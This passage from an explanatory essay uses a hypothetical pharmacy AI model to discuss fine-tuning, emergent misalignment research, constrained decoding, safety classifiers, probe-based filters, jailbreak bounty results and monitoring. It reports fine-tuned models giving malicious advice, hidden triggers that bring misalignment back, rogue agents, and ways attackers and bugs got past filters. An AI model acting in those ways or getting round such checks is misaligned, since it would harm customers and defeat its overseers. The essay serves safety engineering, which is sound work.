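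The pharmacy's starting rate of 1 in 100,000 is about the lowest rate researchers have checked on complete answers. The pharmacy's limit of 2.7 in a billion is several thousand times lower. The pharmacy can use these methods to find out whether a change to the model has cut the failure rate tenfold, but an estimate of 2.7 in a billion would rest on assumptions that nobody has tested at that level for complete answers about medicines.

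## Training the failure down and ruling outputs out

To cut the pharmacy assistant's overdoses from ten a day to one a year, a developer can train the model further to make wrong doses less likely, or restrict the software around it to make certain answers impossible. Training works on any failure that someone can give examples of, but it normally leaves some chance of the failure. A restriction can reduce that chance to zero, but only for failures that a written rule can describe.

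### Training against the failure

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model. In its simplest form, developers train the model on questions with correct answers, using the same penalty as in its original training. Each example lowers the score of a wrong token in proportion to that token's current probability. If the wrong token "800" has a probability of 1 in 100,000, an example containing the correct "400" lowers the score of "800" only a hundred-thousandth as much as it would if the model had been sure of "800". Correct examples therefore fix common mistakes quickly and rare ones very slowly.

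Preference training uses the failure itself. The developer pairs a correct answer with a wrong one to the same question, and the training raises the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one. It usually also penalises the model for moving away from its old behaviour. *EXACT* (2026) derives the best possible result of training with such a penalty:

*new p(y) = old p(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z*

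Here *r(y)* is the reward for the answer *y*, *β* sets the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Making a wrong dose 3,650 times less likely relative to the right one requires a reward difference of 8.2*β*, because exp(8.2) is about 3,650. Making it impossible would require an infinite difference. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call such training "support-preserving", because whatever the old model could produce remains possible.

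Studies of a small model's internals are consistent with this. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined GPT-2 after preference training against toxic text and found that the parameters had barely changed and the components that promoted toxic text were still there. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) traced the improvement to many small shifts spread across all the neurons. The five models that Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 times per request had also had safety training, and all five still gave some harmful answers.

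*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves within a theoretical framework that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it, with a probability that rises with the prompt's length. Few pharmacy customers are trying to make the assistant recommend an overdose, but one might cause this accidentally by pasting in a long, misleading web page.

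Training can also miss failures that depend on unusual questions. If the model fails only on questions about grains, its average failure rate is still 1 in 100,000, so a training method that enforces an average limit of 1 in 50,000 won't correct those failures. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, instead give each training example its own limit and its own weight, which grows for as long as that example breaks the limit. In three tasks with small language models, this reduced the worst violations and largely preserved performance. The training data must still include questions about grains for the method to correct failures on them.

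### A real reduction or a lucky day

If the pharmacy counts ten failures in a million answers before retraining and five in a million afterwards, the drop is weak evidence that the retraining worked. If retraining had no effect, each of the 15 failures was equally likely to fall in either batch, and the chance of five or fewer in the second batch is 15 percent. By the same calculation, the chance is 4.6 percent for a drop from ten to three and 0.6 percent for a drop from ten to one. For rarer failures, the pharmacy would need the estimation methods already described.

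The result of a training run also depends partly on chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five models fine-tuned in the same way and found that their harmfulness scores varied. A developer who trains five versions and keeps the best should therefore test that version again on new questions, since it may have scored best by chance.

An assistant that answers every question with "ask a pharmacist" never overstates a dose, so the pharmacy also has to count unnecessary refusals. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning blocks over 95 percent of unsafe prompts on some benchmarks but also makes models refuse harmless requests. Refusals are also a poor measure of safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that models complied with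 requests more often than they gave harmful answers, because some of the answers they gave when complying were safe.

### Side effects on unrelated answers

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers to questions unrelated to the training examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported an extreme case in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that were not about programming.

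The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had selected after seeing the results, but only 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

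In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI with wrong advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause this kind of behavior. They also found a pattern in the model's internal activity that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. They suggest that the model had learned many kinds of character from its original training text, and that imitating a bad one was an easy way to fit the new examples.

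Later results differ on how common this is. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured misaligned answers in 26.8 percent of 1,344 cases after training on bad medical advice, 34.5 percent for finance and 27.3 percent for sports. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code reduced alignment in all four model families it tested, including the newer Qwen3.5. But when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both training runs.

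Training examples may not have to be malicious to cause misalignment. *Position* (2026), a sceptical paper, reports misaligned answers in 5.9 and 4.5 percent of coherent responses after training on unusual but harmless preferences, close to the 4 percent that another group found with insecure code.

The pharmacy would be in a much better position than these experiments because it would train on correct answers, but it can't assume that its data are free of errors. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment in a model when 25 percent of its health examples were subtly wrong. For code, the figure was 75 percent.

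### Limiting the side effects

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several remedies that a developer can apply during training. They deliberately trained a seven-billion-parameter model on bad advice and measured how far the damage spread. They also checked whether the model had still learned what the examples taught, since a remedy that blocks all learning would be useless. These are the results for medical advice, from one run each:

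| Remedy | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Adding an "evil" pattern to the model's activity during training only | 0.2% | 29.7% |
| Telling the model to be evil during training only | 9.8% | 52.5% |
| Mixing in 5% ordinary examples, chosen at random | 4.4% | 52.0% |
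| Mixing in 5% ordinary examples, chosen for the purpose | 1.5% | 52.4% |

The "evil" pattern helps because training no longer has to push the model in that direction to fit the bad examples. But in a separate test with reinforcement learning (training by reward), the pattern stopped a model from improving at mathematics. The penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols. Mixing selected examples into the training data caused neither problem. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than misaligned models did, and removed refusals, which had made the trained model's answers less coherent. The same model trained on correct medical advice gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

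A good result on general questions may be misleading, though. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations. Even at 90 percent insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, but the figure rose to 25 percent when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Dubiński and colleagues still think such remedies may be worth using, because they reduce misbehaviour both with and without these cues.

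Stopping the training early takes fewer resources, but the evidence for it is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that the affected models had learned an average of 93 percent of the task before misalignment appeared. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from five smaller models, in which unsafe answers on other subjects rose predictably with unsafe answers on the training subject. Changing the length or speed of training reduced this spread mostly by teaching the model less. Training only the last three layers worked better because the model could learn the behaviour with less spread to other subjects.

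The choice of subject may explain much of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein's main experiment used code, which is very different from the questions in their misalignment test. They found the task and the side effects harder to separate with medical data. A pharmacy should therefore not rely on early stopping alone.

The pharmacy would mix some general examples into the training data, have a pharmacist check the training answers, and rerun its tests on unrelated subjects after training. Some of those tests should resemble the training data in wording and format. The pharmacy should also repeat the dose tests after every later round of training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that later training on harmless data can erase a behaviour that a model had learned, even when its abilities remain intact. Training meant to make the assistant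 more polite might therefore bring the overdoses back.

### Making an output impossible

A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but the software that draws the tokens can remove some of them first. Programmers use this to force an answer into a fixed format, which they describe with a grammar (rules for which sequences of symbols are valid) or a schema (a list of fields and their permitted values). The pharmacy's schema could have two fields:

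```
{"medicine": a name from the catalogue,
 "action": "show_max_dose" or "ask_pharmacist"}
```

The software then repeats these steps for every token:

1. It works out which tokens could come next without breaking the format. After `"action": "`, only the beginnings of the two permitted values qualify.
2. The model computes its scores for the whole vocabulary as usual.
3. The software replaces the score of every other token with minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is 0, those tokens get a probability of exactly zero.
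4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, draws a token, and updates its position in the format.

If *A* is the set of permitted tokens, the formula becomes

*p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ∈A exp(zⱼ / T)* for tokens in *A*, and *p(i) = 0* for all others.

Unlike training, this works at any temperature and for any prompt. Whatever a customer writes, the answer will contain a name from the catalogue and one of two actions. The main exception is an answer that reaches its length limit before the closing bracket. Ordinary code should detect and reject such answers.

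The restriction does nothing to make the content correct, and a badly designed schema can make it worse. Suppose a customer asks about a medicine that the pharmacy doesn't sell, and the only permitted names are those of two medicines with similar names:

| Next part of the answer | Model's own probability | After the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| "not in the catalogue" | 90% | 0% |
| medicine A | 8% | 80% |
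| medicine B | 2% | 20% |

The model put the probability that neither permitted name was right at 90 percent, but the software returned one of them anyway, producing a wrong answer that looks confident. Adding "unknown" to the permitted names solves the problem.

### Values and permissions outside the model

The schema has no field for the dose. In the earlier version of this program, the model wrote a number and ordinary code compared it with the label. It is simpler not to let the model write the number:

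```
def reply(medicine, action):
    if action != "show_max_dose" or medicine not in LABEL_MAX_MG:
        return "Please ask a pharmacist."
    dose = LABEL_MAX_MG[medicine]
    return f"The most {medicine} you can take at once is {dose} mg."
```

Whatever the model does, this function can only give the customer numbers that are in the table. A programmer can test the function with a few cases and then check the table against the labels. Somebody may still have copied a label wrongly. The model may also pick the wrong medicine, but the reply now names the medicine, so the customer has a chance to notice.

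Questions that need a free-text answer, such as what to do about a headache that keeps coming back, are harder to handle because free text can imply a dose without stating one. The pharmacy could block every token that contains a digit, but the model could still write "take a couple more" or "double what you had this morning". Blocking those words too would make it hard for the model to write anything useful about medicines.

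Suppose 90% of the assistant's overdoses occur in answers to direct questions about the maximum dose. The table removes those, apart from mix-ups between medicines, and leaves about one failure a day in free text. This is a large improvement but still 365 times the limit. The pharmacy could send all questions that need free-text answers to a pharmacist, but it would lose much of the assistant's purpose. Otherwise, the pharmacy has to rely on training and on learned checks of the text.

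Permissions can rule out actions in the same way. Read-only access to prescriptions prevents the model from changing one, whatever it outputs, whereas an instruction never to change a prescription only makes the change less likely.

Limits on single actions can leave gaps. A rule that caps each refund at $50 still allows a hundred refunds of $50, so the programmer also needs a cap on the total. An assistant that can't edit a prescription but can send messages could still tell a customer to ignore the prescribed dose.

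### Proofs about small networks

Proving that the model itself never gives a wrong dose would be better still. Urban and Miné review methods for proving properties of learned models. Most of these methods apply to trained neural networks. One family, abstract interpretation, follows a whole range of inputs through the calculation at once.

The one-neuron dose model from earlier rejected an order when max(0, dose − 408) was above zero. Suppose a developer changes the constant to 400 and wants to prove that the model now rejects every dose from 401 to 10,000 mg. Subtracting 400 from both ends of the range gives 1 to 9,600. Every number in that range is above zero, so the model rejects all those doses, including fractional ones. With the old constant, the output ranges from 0 to 9,592. The proof fails because that range includes zero, and in this case the model does make an error, since it accepts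 doses from 401 to 408 mg.

A proof can also fail when the model is right. If two neurons both pass on the dose unchanged and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. A tool that tracks only the range of each neuron ignores the fact that the two values are equal, so it calculates a result between −9,599 and 9,599. This overestimate grows from layer to layer. The tool can split the inputs into smaller ranges or use a more exact method, but both take longer.

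As with conventional programs, somebody has to state the desired property precisely. Urban and Miné point out that if a tool assumes exact arithmetic, somebody also has to check the effect of rounding separately. In one of the best-known early successes, in 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks for a proposed aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had five inputs and 300 neurons. Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually reduces its accuracy somewhat.

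Formal proof is hard for a language model with seven billion parameters, which has hundreds of thousands of neurons and uses them again for every token. The lack of a specification is an even bigger obstacle, because nobody has a precise description of every sentence that implies an overdose. Formal proof is practical for the pharmacy's table lookup but not for its assistant.

### Bounds on what a language model will write

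In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) prove a weaker guarantee for much larger models. Their method limits the probability that a model will write a particular text outside its subject, whatever the prompt. It adds a small guide model, trained only on text about the permitted subject. The guide model doesn't receive the user's prompt, so a clever prompt can't influence it directly.

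The main model writes an answer *y* of *N* tokens to a prompt *x*. Let *L(y|x)* be the main model's probability for that answer and *G(y)* the guide's. The software releases the answer only if

*L(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · G(y)*

where *k* sets how strict the check is. If the answer fails, the main model tries again, up to *T* times, and then the system declines to answer. An answer that passes had a probability of at most 2ᵏᴺ · *G(y)* on each try, so its probability over all the tries is at most

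*T · 2ᵏᴺ · G(y)*

This bound does not depend on the prompt. If the guide assigns an extremely low probability to a text about tax fraud, no prompt can make the whole system likely to produce it.

Emde and colleagues tested this on medical questions, using a main model with eight billion parameters and a guide with 184 million. They measured the cost by combining the main model's score on PubMedQA, a medical test, with a check on whether the system would have released the correct answer:

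| Largest permitted probability of any off-topic text in the test set | Score |
|---|---|
| no limit | 73.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 47.7% |

Emde and colleagues give the example of an operator who receives ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year, and suggest a limit of about one in a billion. The pharmacy has almost the same traffic and tolerance. But the limit applies to each text separately. If there were a thousand forbidden texts, each with a probability of one in a billion, the chance of getting one of them would be one in a million, or about one a day for the pharmacy. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every forbidden text, so they calculate the limit from a finite set of examples.

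An answer that recommends an overdose is also on topic. "The most you can take at once is 800 mg" is an ordinary medical sentence, and the guide might rate it about as likely as the correct one. Emde and colleagues say that a guide may be unable to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. It also can't check whether an answer fits the question, because it isn't given the question. In their example, "once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns but bad advice about how often to shower. Their method could keep the pharmacy assistant from helping with tax fraud, but it offers no useful guarantee about the dose.

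## Filtering inputs and outputs

Looking up the dose in a table protects customers who ask a direct question, but not those who need a free-text answer. For them, the pharmacy can check each answer before the customer sees it and block any that seems to recommend an overdose. A check like this on a single input or output is called a filter. A filter will raise some false alarms and let some failures through. Its miss rate is the share of failures it lets through.

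### Written patterns and learned classifiers

The simplest filter is a written pattern. A programmer could search each answer for a number followed by "mg" and block the answer if the number is above the label's maximum. The search is fast, and a tester can check it at 400 and 401 mg like any other rule. But it blocks "never take 800 mg" and allows "take a couple more". The programmer can add patterns for those sentences, but customers will soon receive others that nobody anticipated.

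A learned classifier is a model trained to sort texts into groups, such as answers that recommend an overdose and acceptable answers, and it can take the whole sentence into account. *StepShield* (2026) compared a filter made of written patterns with a language model acting as judge, using records of AI agents, about 8 percent of which had gone rogue. The pattern filter caught 86 percent of the rogue agents but also flagged 78 percent of the others. The language model caught 95.4 percent and flagged 5.6 percent of the others. Patterns work better when the failure has a fixed form, like the insecure line of code that Reichherzer and colleagues detected with a parser.

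A classifier may do badly on kinds of failure that its makers didn't have in mind. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a ready-made safety classifier from Meta. It caught 85 percent of the violations in one collection but only 54 percent of the cases in which someone had planted malicious instructions for an agent, with false alarm rates of 9 and 10 percent respectively. A pharmacy's general safety filter may let through "take 800 mg" when that dose is an overdose, because nothing in the sentence is offensive or criminal. The pharmacy needs a filter trained and tested on overdoses.

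### Questions, answers and whole exchanges

An input filter checks the customer's question before the model answers. It can stop the questions about grains, which fail every time, but it can do little about unlucky draws, because the question looks the same whether the model is about to write 400 or 800.

An output filter checks the answer, so it can catch a wrong number whatever caused it. But some answers make sense only alongside the question. If a customer asks "Can I take four?" and the assistant replies "Yes, that's fine", neither message alone reveals an overdose. To detect one, the filter needs the whole exchange, the name of the medicine and the strength of the tablets.

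Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waits for the end may act too late. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an output filter that estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the text as soon as the estimate is too high. The pharmacy's answers are short, so it could hold each one back until the filter has checked it.

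### Scores and thresholds

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the filter flags the text. When the classifier is a language model, it outputs a token such as "unsafe", and *TWGuard* (2026) describes using that token's probability as the score. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms.

Setting a threshold only works if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a classifier that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, and found that 99.8 percent of its scores were at zero or one. The verdict is already determined by the time the classifier starts to write it, so a threshold has almost nothing to separate. The classifier kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful cases when it was held to a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

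### The base-rate sum

Suppose the pharmacy puts a good filter on its original assistant, which overstates a dose ten times in a million answers a day. The filter catches 95 percent of failures and has a false alarm rate of 0.05 percent. On an average day:

- Failures caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Failures missed: 10 × 0.05 = 0.5
- Good answers flagged: 999,990 × 0.0005 ≈ 500
- Share of flags that are right: 9.5 / 509.5 ≈ 1.9 percent

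So about 53 of every 54 flags are false alarms. One overdose still reaches a customer every two days, or about 183 a year, and the pharmacy will tolerate only one a year.

The general formula, for a failure rate *r*, a share of failures caught *c* and a false alarm rate *f*, is

*share of flags that are right = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)*

When failures are much rarer than false alarms, this is roughly *rc/f*. For half of the pharmacy's flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000. The share of correct flags also falls when the model improves. If retraining makes overdoses ten times rarer, only 0.19 percent of the same filter's flags will be right.

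The base rate also explains why published figures can look so much better. *StepShield* calculates that if 8.1 percent of agents are rogue, a rate it calls realistic, 60 percent of its language-model judge's flags are right. Among the pharmacy's answers, the same judge would raise 56,000 false alarms a day, and about one flag in 5,900 would be right.

Whether a low share matters depends on what the pharmacy does with a flag. If the software withholds the answer and refers the customer to a pharmacist, one customer in 2,000 is slightly inconvenienced, which seems acceptable for stopping 9.5 overdoses. If a person has to read every flag at a minute each, the work takes eight and a half hours a day. One pharmacist could nearly manage that, but anyone who has just approved 50 harmless answers in a row may approve the next one too quickly. The pharmacy should add answers with known overdoses to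 the queue to measure how often this happens.

Reviewers can also start with the most suspicious cases. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding and includes a priority score for human review. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. Those percentages measure agreement with the other classifier, so a harm that both fail to detect doesn't count as a miss. At the same false alarm rate, the pharmacy would have 10,000 false alarms a day.

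### Choosing the threshold

The pharmacy's filter might perform like this at four different thresholds:

| Failures caught | False alarm rate | Good answers flagged per day | Flags that are right | Overdoses missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.005% | 50 | 14% | 730 |
| 95% | 0.05% | 500 | 1.9% | 183 |
| 99% | 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 37 |
| 99.9% | 20% | 200,000 | 0.005% | 4 |

Raising the share of overdoses caught from 80 to 95 percent catches another 1.5 a day and adds 450 false alarms, or 300 for each extra overdose caught. If a pharmacist reads them all, that is five hours of work per overdose. Going from 95 to 99 percent adds 23,750 false alarms per extra overdose caught, or about ten weeks of full-time reading. The pharmacy should keep lowering the threshold as long as avoiding another overdose is worth the additional false alarms. With human review, it would probably stop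 near 95 percent. With automatic referral it might go further, although the filter would then withhold good answers from 10,000 customers a day. None of these thresholds would cut overdoses to one a year, so the pharmacy will need other safeguards.

The figures in such a table have to come from data, and a threshold that looked right in testing may raise more false alarms than expected. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal calibration to put a guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate. Suppose the pharmacy scores 9,999 acceptable answers and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score. If the next acceptable answer comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 10,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5 in 10,000 chance, or 0.05 percent, of landing in the top five and raising a false alarm.

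In a test on emails with Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, this cut the false alarm rate from 4.0 to 0.8 percent, but the share of bad emails caught fell from 93.8 to 87.5 percent, which doubled the miss rate. If 2 percent of emails were bad, the share of flags that were correct would rise from 32 to 69 percent. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and it no longer holds if the traffic changes, for example because the pharmacy begins to sell children's medicines.

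An operator who cares more about misses can use what *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) calls a "pessimistic" threshold, set at the lowest score among all known harmful cases. The filter then misses none of those cases, but it can still miss new ones. If the pharmacy has collected 300 overdoses, the next one of the same sort has a 1 in 301 chance of scoring below them all, and an overdose of a new sort could get any score.

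Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the model's filters to react to many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". According to Anthropic, the filters fired in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and a less capable model then took over the request. The margin was widest in biology, where the filters blocked almost every question.

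Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the filters were diverting about 85 percent fewer biology requests. The staff had rewritten the description of what the filter should and shouldn't block, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. Simply raising the threshold would have diverted fewer harmless requests but let more harmful ones through, whereas a better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake. But retraining took weeks, far longer than the moment it takes to change a threshold.

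### Constitutional Classifiers++

The most thoroughly documented filter on a commercial chatbot is Anthropic's, which blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its main attackers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most of the forbidden questions in a subject.

Sharma and colleagues built the first generation of these classifiers. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had a language model produce examples of each. They translated and reworded the examples to add variety, then trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. A pharmacy's constitution could restrict recommending a dose above the label and permit warning against one.

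An early version of Anthropic's classifiers was hard to defeat but refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. For a later version, which covered only chemical weapons, the researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false alarms. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 86 to 4.4 percent, while computing costs rose by 23.7 percent. Refusals of harmless questions rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

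In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to make the system stronger while using less compute. Testers had found ways to make the question and the answer each look harmless when a classifier checked them separately. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the answer in the context of the question. The new classifier was harder to get past, but it took 50 percent more compute to run.

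The researchers split the work into two stages to save money. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. The small one can raise many false alarms, because each one only uses some computing time and the user never notices. If the small classifier costs a third as much to run as the large one and passes on 10 percent of traffic, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the large one on everything. The small classifier accounts for more than three quarters of that total, so the researchers looked for something cheaper to replace it.

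They chose a probe, a tiny classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its text. While a language model writes, its neurons produce numbers that the software normally uses once and discards. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

*score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b*

Here each *a* is one neuron's output at the current token, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many. The system averages the score over neighbouring tokens so one odd word doesn't trigger it.

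The final system handles each exchange as follows:

1. The probe scores the exchange while the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is writing.
2. If the score passes a threshold, which happens for about 5.5 percent of traffic, a stronger classifier reads the question and the answer.
3. The software combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

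The probe and the classifier each score an exchange in log odds, where zero means even chances. A probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −5, for example, combine to −0.6, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a probe score that indicates a problem. Including the probe's score helps because the probe and the classifier tend to be wrong about different exchanges.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, with cost relative to their own rebuilt version of the first generation. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's:

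| Design | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

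The final design uses about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier, and Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1 percent. The refusal rate of 0.05 percent comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025, when the filter ran in "shadow" mode, scoring exchanges without acting on them. That rate includes any deserved refusals, so the false alarm rate should be slightly lower. The saving in computation is a clearer achievement than the drop in refusals from the 0.38 percent published in 2025, because the rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073 percent and two of the other designs refused less than the final one.

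With two-stage screening, an overdose that the pharmacy's probe misses would never reach the stronger classifier. If the probe escalates 99 percent of overdoses, and the probe and classifier together then catch 96 percent of those, the system catches 0.99 × 0.96, or 95 percent. The probe's threshold for escalation therefore has to be low. Anthropic's system escalates about 110 exchanges for each one it refuses.

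### What adversarial testing measures

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system for rewards of up to $35,000. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work, but no universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give.

Attackers don't sample at random, so one weakness in 198,000 attempts doesn't imply a miss rate of 1 in 198,000. They study each refusal and change their approach, which makes the attempts depend on one another, and somebody who has found a gap can use it repeatedly. The miss rate for that person could be close to 100 percent. The other 197,999 attempts are little evidence of how the filter would treat a bad answer that an ordinary user gets by chance.

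The comparison between designs is also less certain than it appears in the table. If the final design were no stronger than the rebuilt old one, the testers would still have found at most one weakness in it about 15 percent of the time, even assuming independent attempts. With one event in 198,000 trials, the upper limit on the rate is 4.74/198,000, or 0.024 per thousand, which is above the old design's measured rate of 0.019 per thousand.

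The hours measure effort. They suggest that skilled people with a financial motive need days of work to get past the filter, which deters many attackers and gives the operator time to notice the others. This applies to the people who took part and the reward they were offered. Nobody in the bounty programme had found a universal jailbreak for the design with a small and a large classifier, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Similarly, none of the 113 reports that Sharma and colleagues received on their early version described a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic's later summary mentions one from a bounty programme.

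Claude Fable 5 went through more testing than any of these. By Anthropic's count, its own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours testing it. None found a universal jailbreak, though the British institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Within three days of the launch, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the filters. Anthropic considered it minor because weaker models could produce the same results. A retrained classifier now blocks that technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags more harmless programming requests than before. The 99 percent figure applies only to that technique, and future attackers will presumably try others.

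The pharmacy's customers aren't trying to defeat its filter, so the pharmacy can measure the filter's miss rate from a random sample of real overdoses. To estimate a miss rate of about 5 percent to within one percentage point, it would need around 1,800 overdoses, which would take six months to collect at ten a day, and someone would have to find them without relying on the filter. Adversarial testers can still help by adding new kinds of failure to the test set, for example by thinking of questions about grains and drams. The pharmacy then has to estimate how common each kind is.

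### The filter's own rare failures

A learned filter has the same weaknesses as the model it checks, such as sensitivity to wording. It can also be confidently wrong. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate classifiers it tested, made substantially more errors with over 90 percent confidence than the paper's own model did. Slightly lowering the threshold for flagging won't catch an overdose that the filter classifies as harmless with high confidence.

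Filters also work less well on inputs unlike their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, found that probes trained on short texts failed to work well on very long ones. A pharmacy that tested its filter on one-line questions should test it again on messages containing a customer's entire medical history. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) says that probes alone are known to be less accurate than classifiers built from language models, so developers often pair the two.

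Other misses come from faults in how the classifier is deployed. Sharma and colleagues report that, during the bounty programme for their early version, a programming error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. Miss rates measured in the laboratory include neither kind of error. The pharmacy can guard against both by sending a known overdose through the live system every few minutes and checking that nothing comes out.

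## Monitoring a running system and falling back safely

A filter judges one question or answer at a time, but some failures only become visible over a longer period. A customer may ask five questions that are each harmless but whose answers add up to an overdose, or a faulty label update at noon may spoil the assistant's answers all afternoon. The pharmacy therefore needs a monitor, which follows the running system over time and raises an alarm when it finds such a failure. It also needs a fallback, which is what the system does instead when a filter or monitor detects a problem. Fallbacks can fail too, as they did with Cruise's and Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco.

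### What a monitor can watch

One thing to watch for is input unlike anything the developers tested. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, give the example of a camera system that must recognise stop signs on German streets and may miss at most 2 in 1,000 without a warning. If the car never left those streets, a test would be enough. With 100,000 images of stop signs, the system would have to miss fewer than 149 to meet the limit with 99.99 percent confidence. But the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can test every such case, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the model fails on every input outside its intended scope:

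*failure probability ≤ q · (1 − u) + u*

*q* is the chance of failure within the scope, and *u* is the share of inputs outside it. If *u* is 0.0005, *q* can be at most about 0.0015 instead of 0.002.

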